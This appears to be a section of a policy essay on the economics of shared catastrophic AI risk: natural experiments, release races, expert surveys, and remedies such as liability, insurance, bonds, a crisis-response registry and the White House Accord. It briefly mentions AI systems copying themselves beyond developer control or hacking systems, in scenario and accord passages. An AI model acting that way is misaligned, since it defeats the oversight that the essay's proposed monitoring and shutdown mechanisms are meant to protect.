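### Releases, restrictions and pauses as experiments

Developers sometimes make a model available in one place before another. Suppose severe incidents rise from 10 to 18 in a country that gets a model six months early, and from 10 to 13 in a similar country without the model. The difference between the two increases suggests that the model caused 5 incidents.

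This method works well for local harm, such as bad medical advice, but it reveals less the more fully the two countries share a danger, so it works badly for the risk at issue here. If people in the first country used the model to attack the second, some of the second country's 3 extra incidents were also due to the model, and the comparison subtracts them when it should add them. A catastrophe that spread to both countries equally would not appear in the difference.

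Restricted access has a different weakness, because the developer chooses the users. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to organisations it chose partly because they would use it for defence, so a low rate of misuse among them would be weak evidence of what the public would do. A fairer test would admit some organisations from a waiting list at random and compare them with those still waiting, though developers are unlikely to include possible terrorists in the random selection.

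An 18-day suspension of all AI models would be too short for a useful comparison of severe incidents before and during it, although this seems the simplest test. At four severe incidents a year, 18 days would normally contain 0.2 incidents, so there would be an 82 percent chance of seeing none even if the suspension had no effect. Near misses would allow a better comparison if they were more frequent. At 400 a year, about 20 would normally happen in 18 days, and a fall to 10 would be unlikely to be chance.

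The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were poor tests of whether severe incidents depend on total deployment. They mostly stopped training and testing while customers kept using released models, so they could provide some evidence about laboratory accidents but little about deployment. They also began after unusually bad periods, so incidents would probably have become less frequent anyway.

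Abraham and colleagues found that the adjusted danger from deepfakes fell after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020, but not after the broader international agreements and laws of 2022 to 2024. They suggest that rules work when they apply to a platform that can enforce them. The timing may also explain the difference, because there was much less to control before the jump of March 2022.

### What the timing of releases can show

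If competition makes developers release models too early, their release dates might show it. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, models two firms whose products become better and safer the longer the firms develop them. In the model, the first firm to release wins a larger market share, so both release earlier than would be best for society.

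We would then expect rival models to come out close together, and the time between releases to shrink as more firms reach the frontier. A new competitor would make the others hurry. A firm with a large technical lead would wait longer than one with a small lead. Firms unsure how much harm a model will do would release it in stages, but with fewer and shorter stages when being first is more valuable.

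Qi finds support for some of this. In November 2025, xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new models within about two weeks. GPT-3.5 came 29 months after GPT-3, and GPT-4 followed only four months later. Qi also argues that rivals sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

These cases are consistent with a race, but they don't show that releases came too early. Companies that buy the same new chips and read the same research may finish their models at about the same time even if they ignore each other. The GPT models all came from OpenAI, so the gaps between their releases don't measure how quickly one firm follows another. Qi also chose the examples after the fact. In a stronger test, researchers would predict the gap before a competitor entered and then check the prediction against every frontier release.

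Even a perfect forecast of release dates would not show whether severe incidents followed. Qi's model assumes that a less developed product does more harm. In the version with staged releases, the harm is proportional to the number of people who can use the product.

The dates could still help researchers measure how dangerous it is to rush a release. When a rival's surprise release leads a developer to bring its own model forward, the reason for the hurry is unrelated to how safe the model is, so researchers could compare incidents after such releases with incidents after unhurried ones. This comparison would not measure the danger of total use, because the rival's release also puts another model into people's hands.

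### Asking experts instead

Because there are so few severe incidents to count, researchers often ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society.

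The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10 percent chance of leading to catastrophe if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The average estimate for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or weapon design, was 21.5 percent. With practical safety measures, five risks stayed above 10 percent, and all 24 were above 5 percent.

The incident record can't rule out such numbers. A 21.5 percent chance over five years is a hazard of about 4.8 percent a year, which would give an 82 percent chance of four years without such an event. Saeri and colleagues say the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

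The risks also overlap too much to be combined as if they were independent. If 18 of them were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent, a figure the study does not give. Competition between developers, one of the 24 risks, would do its damage mainly by making other risks worse. Inequality and unemployment, another of the 24, could cause enormous losses without any single incident.

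The survey is good evidence that many people who study AI are worried about extreme losses. It doesn't show which of the four ways in which incidents might depend on deployment is right, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask how the probabilities would change with the amount of use. In a future survey, researchers could ask how the probabilities would change if use doubled while the models stayed the same, and if the models improved while use stayed the same. If experts gave the same answer to both questions, they would probably be thinking about AI progress in general.

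*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for getting experts to be more specific. One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is and how much it would cost. The groups repeat this with new stories and update their estimates when real events happen. The aim is to avoid the common mistake of treating the worst event so far as the worst one possible.

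The idea of estimating losses from a specific scenario comes from American terrorism insurance. The government has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Nothing like this has happened, but insurers can make the estimate because they know which nearby buildings they cover. In a comparable AI scenario, a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent and leaves it in twenty New York subway cars, which 5,000 people ride before the system shuts down.

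The estimates feed into a model in which catastrophes occur at random at some average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. If underwriters put the rate at 2 percent a year and the average loss at $50 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. They could then estimate the same scenario with twice as much AI in use. If they raised the rate to 3 percent and the average loss to $80 billion, the expected loss would be $2.4 billion a year, and they could see how much of the increase came from more frequent disasters and how much from larger ones. But the simplest form of the model assumes that the rate is constant and unrelated to the size of the losses. Underwriters would have to drop both assumptions to represent a danger that grows with use.

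The method's obvious weakness is that underwriters know much less about AI than about buildings in Atlanta. A detailed story can also seem more likely than it is, even though each added detail makes it less probable. But separate estimates for each step would at least show where people disagree. Two experts who both put the risk of an AI-designed nerve agent at 1 percent might disagree about whether the hard part is the design or the laboratory work, and only the design depends much on what developers release.

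### Results that would favour each view

Incident data can show how large the danger is and how widely it is shared, but judging whether developers hold back enough also requires evidence of how they respond to it. The table combines both kinds of evidence and assumes that researchers have accounted for changes in capability and reporting.

| What researchers would measure | Shared danger, too little restraint | Shared danger that makes developers hold back | Releases add little danger or reduce it |
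|---|---|---|---|
| Severe incidents as total use grows | Rise in proportion to use or faster | Rise in proportion or faster until developers slow down, then level off | Stay level or fall |
| One developer's incidents as rivals' use grows | Unchanged or rising | Unchanged or rising | Unchanged or falling |
| Size of the largest losses | Growing share of extreme losses | Growing share until developers slow down | No change, or a smaller share |
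| Who bears the largest losses | Mostly people outside the company responsible | Outsiders, but also every developer on a scale that threatens its future | Mostly the company responsible and its customers |
| Response to a serious near miss at a rival | Developers keep their pace | Developers slow down without an incident of their own | Developers fix the same fault and carry on safely |
| Effect of a common rule on speed | Developers slow down a great deal and near misses fall | Little change, because developers had already slowed down | Little change in near misses, or a rise because defenders get new models later |

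## What would make developers pay for the shared risk

A developer that makes its models safer keeps some of the benefit, because customers who trust a product will pay more for it. The rest of the benefit goes to everyone, including competitors that spent nothing on safety. Economists and lawyers have proposed several ways to make developers pay for the risk they impose on others. Some proposals would limit what developers may do, some would charge them for the risk they create, and some would make them share each other's losses.

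### Which parts of safety are public goods

| Part of safety | Can a developer keep others from benefiting? | Does one company's use leave less for others? |
|---|---|---|
| A reputation for reliable products | Yes | Yes, when it wins customers from rivals |
| Chips and specialists for safety research | Yes | Yes |
| A secret safety finding | Yes, for a while | No |
| A published safety finding | No | No |
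| A lower chance of catastrophe | No | No |

As Blomquist and colleagues point out, safety research uses up scarce resources but often produces knowledge that anyone can use. Suppose a finding costs $10 million to produce and is worth $4 million to the developer that pays for it and $3 million to each of four rivals. It is worth $16 million in total, but no developer would pay for it alone. A government grant of just over $6 million would give one developer a reason to pay the rest.

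Grants are harder to target when safety research also makes models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues list monitoring tools, testing methods and shutdown mechanisms as work that is clearly separate from capability research. Reliability research is not clearly separate because it also improves the product, which gives developers a private reason to pay for it and keep the results secret. Public money would therefore add more if it went to monitoring, testing and shutdown mechanisms.

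Faster safety research may not stop a race, though. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can still race forever even if safety advances almost as fast as capability does at full speed.

Blomquist and colleagues also warn that calling safety a global public good could make the leading developers seem less responsible for it. If companies had to share every safety advance, they might spend less on finding new ones.

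### Promises about what to do in a crisis

Preparing for a crisis is another public good. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. A few companies would bear the cost of keeping staff ready or slowing development. They also gain from staying vague, because a published commitment weakens them in negotiations with regulators and competitors.

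Mengesha proposes a public registry of planned responses. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself beyond its developer's control. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

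A developer could also post a bond that it would lose if it broke its promise. Suppose a promised pause would cost the developer $200 million and it has posted $500 million. If it thinks the authority has a 50 percent chance of catching a breach, it expects to lose $250 million by breaking the promise, so it pauses. At 30 percent, the expected loss is only $150 million, so it carries on.

Companies could protect their bonds by promising to act only in circumstances that will never arise. Under the proposal, the authority would score the plans, and companies with better plans might get government contracts or access to public computing power. Mengesha expects the registry to work better than improvising, but not to guarantee cooperation. Prevention can fail under any view of developers' restraint, so the case for the registry does not depend on which view is right.

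### A common rule or one careful lab

Gan uses his model of three racing labs to compare a common rule with restraint by a single lab. Without any limit, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. The table shows what it would be if one lab, or all three, limited the share of computing power that goes into capability research:

| Limit on research | Rivals' research if one lab accepts it | Catastrophe if one lab accepts it | Catastrophe if the limit binds all three |
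|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case, a lab that is careful on its own achieves less than a third of what the common rule would. By the model's formulas, a lab that accepts the strictest limit on its own also cuts its chance of winning the commercial prize from one in three to about 1 percent. A joint promise would not hold, since each lab would gain by speeding up again.

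Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a single firm's restraint. According to UChicago Harris (2026), their model implies that if one company could convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, rivals also slow down when one lab nearly stops, but only from 50 to 35 percent. Setting an example is therefore a good policy only if rivals respond strongly. The view that a shared danger makes developers hold back implies such a response.

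The common rule fits the view that developers hold back too little. The rule would change little if fear of catastrophe had already slowed them down, and it could do harm if new releases mostly helped defenders.

Even if developers hold back too little, an American rule would not bind foreign developers, and an American company could break it secretly. The best way to deal with foreign competition is to limit how long the rule makes developers wait. If American developers were a year ahead, they could wait almost a year without being overtaken. In Gan's model, a delay of at most a year can still lower the probability of catastrophe to 47 percent. Secret violations are harder to deal with, because a lab gains more by cheating when its rivals obey.

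### Bigger safety budgets

A regulator could instead let labs choose their speed but require them to do more safety research. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every lab uses for safety research from 5 to 25 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. Safer development makes speed less dangerous, so the labs raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent. If they kept it at 50 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall to about 46 percent by the model's formulas.

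At that point, the labs have no computing power left for customers. This is possible only because Gan leaves customer revenue out of the labs' decisions. A real company needs that revenue, so it would probably speed up less, and the safety requirement might work better than it does in the model.

Companies could also meet the requirement by relabelling ordinary product work as safety research. A regulator could reward results instead, such as passing an outside test, but developers would then have a reason to train their models for the test.

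### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it is a single page long. The companies promise four things:

1. They will monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways."
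2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator will assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board will oversee the work and receive the results.

The companies also agree to meet to set safety standards. The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government has not appointed a common auditor for the companies, and they have no single testing method. Gan notes that the text has no penalties and does not require the companies to publish audit results.

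The accord treats each company as responsible for its own technology, which suits dangers that a company can find and fix by itself but does little about a danger that comes from competition. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow down the labs in his model, because each would gain as much as before from going faster. If the audits made safety research 25 percent more productive, the labs would speed up, putting 61 percent of their computing power into capability research. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 66 percent, instead of the 63 percent it would reach if they kept to their old speed.

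The accord could still be a useful first step. A speed limit would need people who can see what happens inside each company, and auditors are already there. A board committee that receives a written warning would also find it harder to claim later that it knew nothing. But the companies choose their own auditors, and an auditor that depends on a company for work has a reason to be lenient.

### Publishing every capability finding

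Gan also considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All the labs then work from the same knowledge, so none can get ahead. Each lab's research brings every lab closer to the end of the takeoff period and adds to the danger they all face. A lab that does a third of the research therefore causes a third of both the progress and the danger, and it weighs the two against each other as the whole industry would. The labs slow to the pace a common rule would set, without anyone ordering them to.

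The result holds only if labs publish all their findings immediately. A lab that publishes six months late has a six-month head start, and the race partly returns. Labs would also have reason to keep their best findings secret.

Publishing research could also help terrorists cause a catastrophe. Gan's model doesn't cover this danger, because its catastrophes come from AI that the developer cannot control. Foreign rivals could also read the research. The labs could limit both problems by sharing findings only with each other, but they would then have to keep outsiders from getting them. Publishing safety findings is much less risky, though it would not remove the race for capability.

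### Fewer companies or a public one

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, an industry with more firms puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so mergers could make AGI safer. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it makes AGI less likely to be catastrophic if the number of firms is below a critical level and more likely if the number is above it. Limiting access to chips could therefore make a catastrophe more likely in an industry with few firms. UChicago Harris quotes Dziuda as favouring policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress.

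With fewer companies, each would have more power over prices and politics, and customers would have fewer alternatives if a model failed. A regulator could control prices, as many governments do for electricity networks, but it would have to understand a fast-changing technology. The policy also works only if competition between firms is a major cause of the danger. Nobody knows the critical number for the real industry, so a government couldn't tell whether to restrict chips or subsidise them.

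The same model supports a cautious public project. If a government project that put safety first had a good chance of reaching AGI, private firms would have less reason to skimp on safety. But the project would be one more group building dangerous AI, and in the version of Gan's model where each lab adds its own hazard, that makes a catastrophe more likely. A government could avoid adding a lab by taking over an existing one. It would still have to keep the project cautious when a foreign rival seemed to be catching up.

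### Charging for the danger

Economists often recommend charging people for the harm their actions do to others, an idea named after Arthur Pigou. In the earlier example of five developers, each extra unit of deployment caused an expected loss of 15, of which the developer counted only 1. A charge of 14 per unit would therefore lead each developer to cut its deployment from 0.95 to 0.25, the best level for everyone.

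Each developer would pay 3.5 in total and expect to end up slightly worse off than if nobody had deployed AI, so all five would probably oppose the charge. The government could divide each developer's payment equally among the other four, which would bring each one's net gain back to 3.1. The charge would still work because no developer would get back any of its own payment.

The harder problem is that nobody knows how large the charge should be. If each unit were only a tenth as dangerous, the right charge would be 1.4, and a charge of 14 would deprive people of much useful AI. If releases made everyone safer, the government should pay developers to release more. But an inexact charge can still help. If the original numbers were correct, a charge of only 4 would achieve as much as a pact among the five developers, without requiring them to trust each other.

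*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fee that labs might pay willingly. An intermediary would arrange for labs to share computing power and data, and would charge them enough to cover the extra risk of catastrophe from their faster progress. A lab that cheated would lose access to future deals. Labs would join only if sharing were worth much more than the fee and direct deals between them were difficult. The paper assumes both conditions, and its proposal also depends on someone being able to calculate the extra risk.

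Another kind of charge is liability, which makes the responsible developer pay after a disaster. Tan finds that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment even though the size of a shared catastrophe cannot. In the earlier example of his model, going first was worth 14 more than letting the rival go first, whether each player lost 100 or 1,000 in the catastrophe. Suppose whoever deploys must also pay 70 if the AGI turns out to be unsafe. At a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, the expected payment is 14, which cancels the advantage of going first. Liability works because a player can avoid it by holding back, whereas both players suffer the shared loss whichever of them deploys.

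After an extinction, no court could collect the 70. A refundable deposit would not help either, because a company that expects a catastrophe to destroy everything it owns would expect to lose the money whether or not it had deposited it. A non-refundable fee of 14 before deployment would remove the advantage just as well. For smaller disasters, courts would first have to establish whose model was responsible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is delayed, spread over many people or hard to trace.

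### Making rivals pay for each other's disasters

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. If a developer can pay at most $100 billion, a $400 billion disaster costs it no more than a $100 billion one, and the victims bear the other $300 billion. Lawyers call a company that can't pay for all the harm it causes judgment-proof.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier developer cannot pay for all the harm it is responsible for, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. The idea comes from the American state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails. Riskier companies would owe more, according to a formula that might use their computing power, the size of their models and their revenue from AI.

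Suppose five equally risky developers can each pay $100 billion. After a $400 billion disaster, the responsible company pays its full $100 billion and the other four pay $75 billion each. If one company's carelessness adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of such a disaster, each rival's expected loss grows by $750 million a year. Together, the four rivals would have reason to spend up to $3 billion a year to stop that carelessness.

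Developers could demand audits, agree on safety practices or share tools for controlling AI. Friedman also expects them to form mutual insurance funds, as large American law firms have done, and to charge careless members more. He argues that developers understand the technology better than regulators and can act faster.

The proposal assumes that developers hold back too little because other people bear most of the losses. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back because they fear a disaster that would put them out of business. The proposal would extend that fear to disasters that the AI industry would otherwise survive.

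A company could become less careful if its rivals have to pay for its mistakes. Friedman's main answer is that the rivals would pay only after the company had used up its own money, so it would lose as much as it does now. If it did become more reckless, its rivals would have more reason to watch it.

This answer also means the careless company has little new reason to be careful. Almost all the improvement depends on its rivals, who may have no way to inspect its models or make it change. The formula would help only if it rewarded good safeguards, but computing power, model size and revenue measure only a company's size. Careful companies might even become less careful, as they do in very long races in the model by Han and colleagues. But the developers in that model can't monitor one another, whereas monitoring is the purpose of Friedman's proposal.

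### What nuclear power shows

American nuclear operators have had a similar arrangement since 1975, under the Price-Anderson Act. Each operator buys about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors share the excess by paying retrospective premiums of up to about $158 million per reactor. With more than 90 reactors, the total comes to roughly $16 billion, and Congress would decide what to do about any further losses. No accident has yet required operators to pay these premiums.

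Nuclear operators monitor each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded in 1979 and whose teams inspect members' plants. But they founded it after the accident at Three Mile Island, when the liability pool had already existed for four years. The limit at the time was only $5 million per reactor, perhaps too little to make anyone inspect a competitor's plant. The operators also had other reasons to inspect each other, since another accident could have led to much stricter rules for all of them. The nuclear industry is good evidence that competitors can inspect each other, but weak evidence that shared liability makes them do it.

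A pool would be less reliable for AI developers than for nuclear operators because there are only a handful of developers, and their ability to pay depends heavily on their share prices. If an AI disaster halved the value of all five companies in the example, they could pay only $250 billion instead of $500 billion. Even the full amount would cover only about 3 percent of a disaster as costly as the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States about $16 trillion according to a figure Friedman cites.

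A fixed limit like the one in the Price-Anderson Act would make the cost predictable and so easier for companies to accept, but it would leave more of the loss to the public. A lower limit would also give each company less reason to watch the others.

### Insurance and catastrophe bonds

Insurers can make a company pay for the risk it creates before anything goes wrong. If an insurer charges a developer $30 million a year when its controls are weak and $10 million when they are strong, the developer can spend $15 million a year on better controls and still save $5 million. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests that insurers could also keep AI agents without adequate controls off the market by refusing to cover them. This would work only if customers or the law required insurance.

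Insurance works best for harms that are common enough to price and small enough to pay for. People who think releases add little shared danger expect most harms to be of this kind. But suppose a developer has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and its policy pays at most $5 billion. The public's expected loss is $1 billion a year, while the insurer's is $5 million, so the insurer has reason to charge for only 0.5 percent of the public's expected loss. A large enough catastrophe would also leave the insurer, like the developer, unable to pay what it owes.

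A government could cover losses above the insurer's limit and charge the developer a fee. The developer would then pay in advance for more of the risk it creates, but the government would have to estimate a probability that nobody can measure. If it charged too little, taxpayers would subsidise the most dangerous developers. Even without government cover, insurers could reduce the chance of some catastrophes by requiring controls that also prevent smaller accidents, such as better isolation of models during testing.

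A catastrophe bond avoids the risk that the insurer can't pay, because investors put up the money in advance. They might place $1 billion in a safe account and receive extra interest every year. If a defined disaster happens, they lose the money and it goes to the victims. If the bond pays out only for disasters involving a particular developer's models, investors will demand more interest when they think that developer is careless. A developer that had to issue such bonds would save money by being careful.

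A bond's definition of the disaster can cause problems. The World Bank's 2017 pandemic bonds paid about $196 million to poor countries after the coronavirus spread, but the strict conditions for payment were not met until the spring of 2020, months after the outbreak began. An AI disaster would be harder to define, since investors and victims might argue for years about whether AI had caused it. A simple rule, such as paying whenever a cyberattack shuts down a power grid for three days, would speed up payment but could reward or punish the wrong developer.

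Bond prices also can't reflect the risk of extinction, because investors who expected to die in a catastrophe would not demand extra interest for losing their money in it. Investors could price a disaster that most people survive, and that price might be useful to regulators, even though it would include a reward for bearing risk as well as an estimate of the danger.

### Agreements that competition law may forbid

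Developers that agreed to slow down could break antitrust law, which forbids competitors to fix prices or limit what they sell. The pact in the five-developer example reduces deployment and raises each developer's expected gain, much as a cartel reduces output and raises profits. A court could not tell from these effects alone whether the developers were protecting the public or exploiting their customers.

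American courts judge some agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Friedman thinks sincere cooperation on safety would plausibly pass this test. Gan points to official guidance that applies the test to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, and he distinguishes agreements about the pace of research from agreements about prices or output. In his model, a common rule frees computing power for serving customers, while a cartel would be unlikely to do so. But customers would wait longer for better AI, and Gan does not claim an antitrust exemption would be harmless. He notes that even the regular meetings under the White House Accord may raise antitrust concerns.

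A safety argument can fail in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful. Developers would be making a similar argument if they defended a pact by saying that competition makes AI dangerous.

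Friedman suggests writing an explicit antitrust exemption into the law that creates shared liability. Established companies might use it to keep out newcomers or to agree on more than safety. Congress could reduce that risk by exempting only published agreements that a regulator had approved and that did not cover prices. It could also set a legal limit on the speed of research, so that companies would not need a private agreement. American antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby together for such a limit, even if they could not legally agree to it among themselves.
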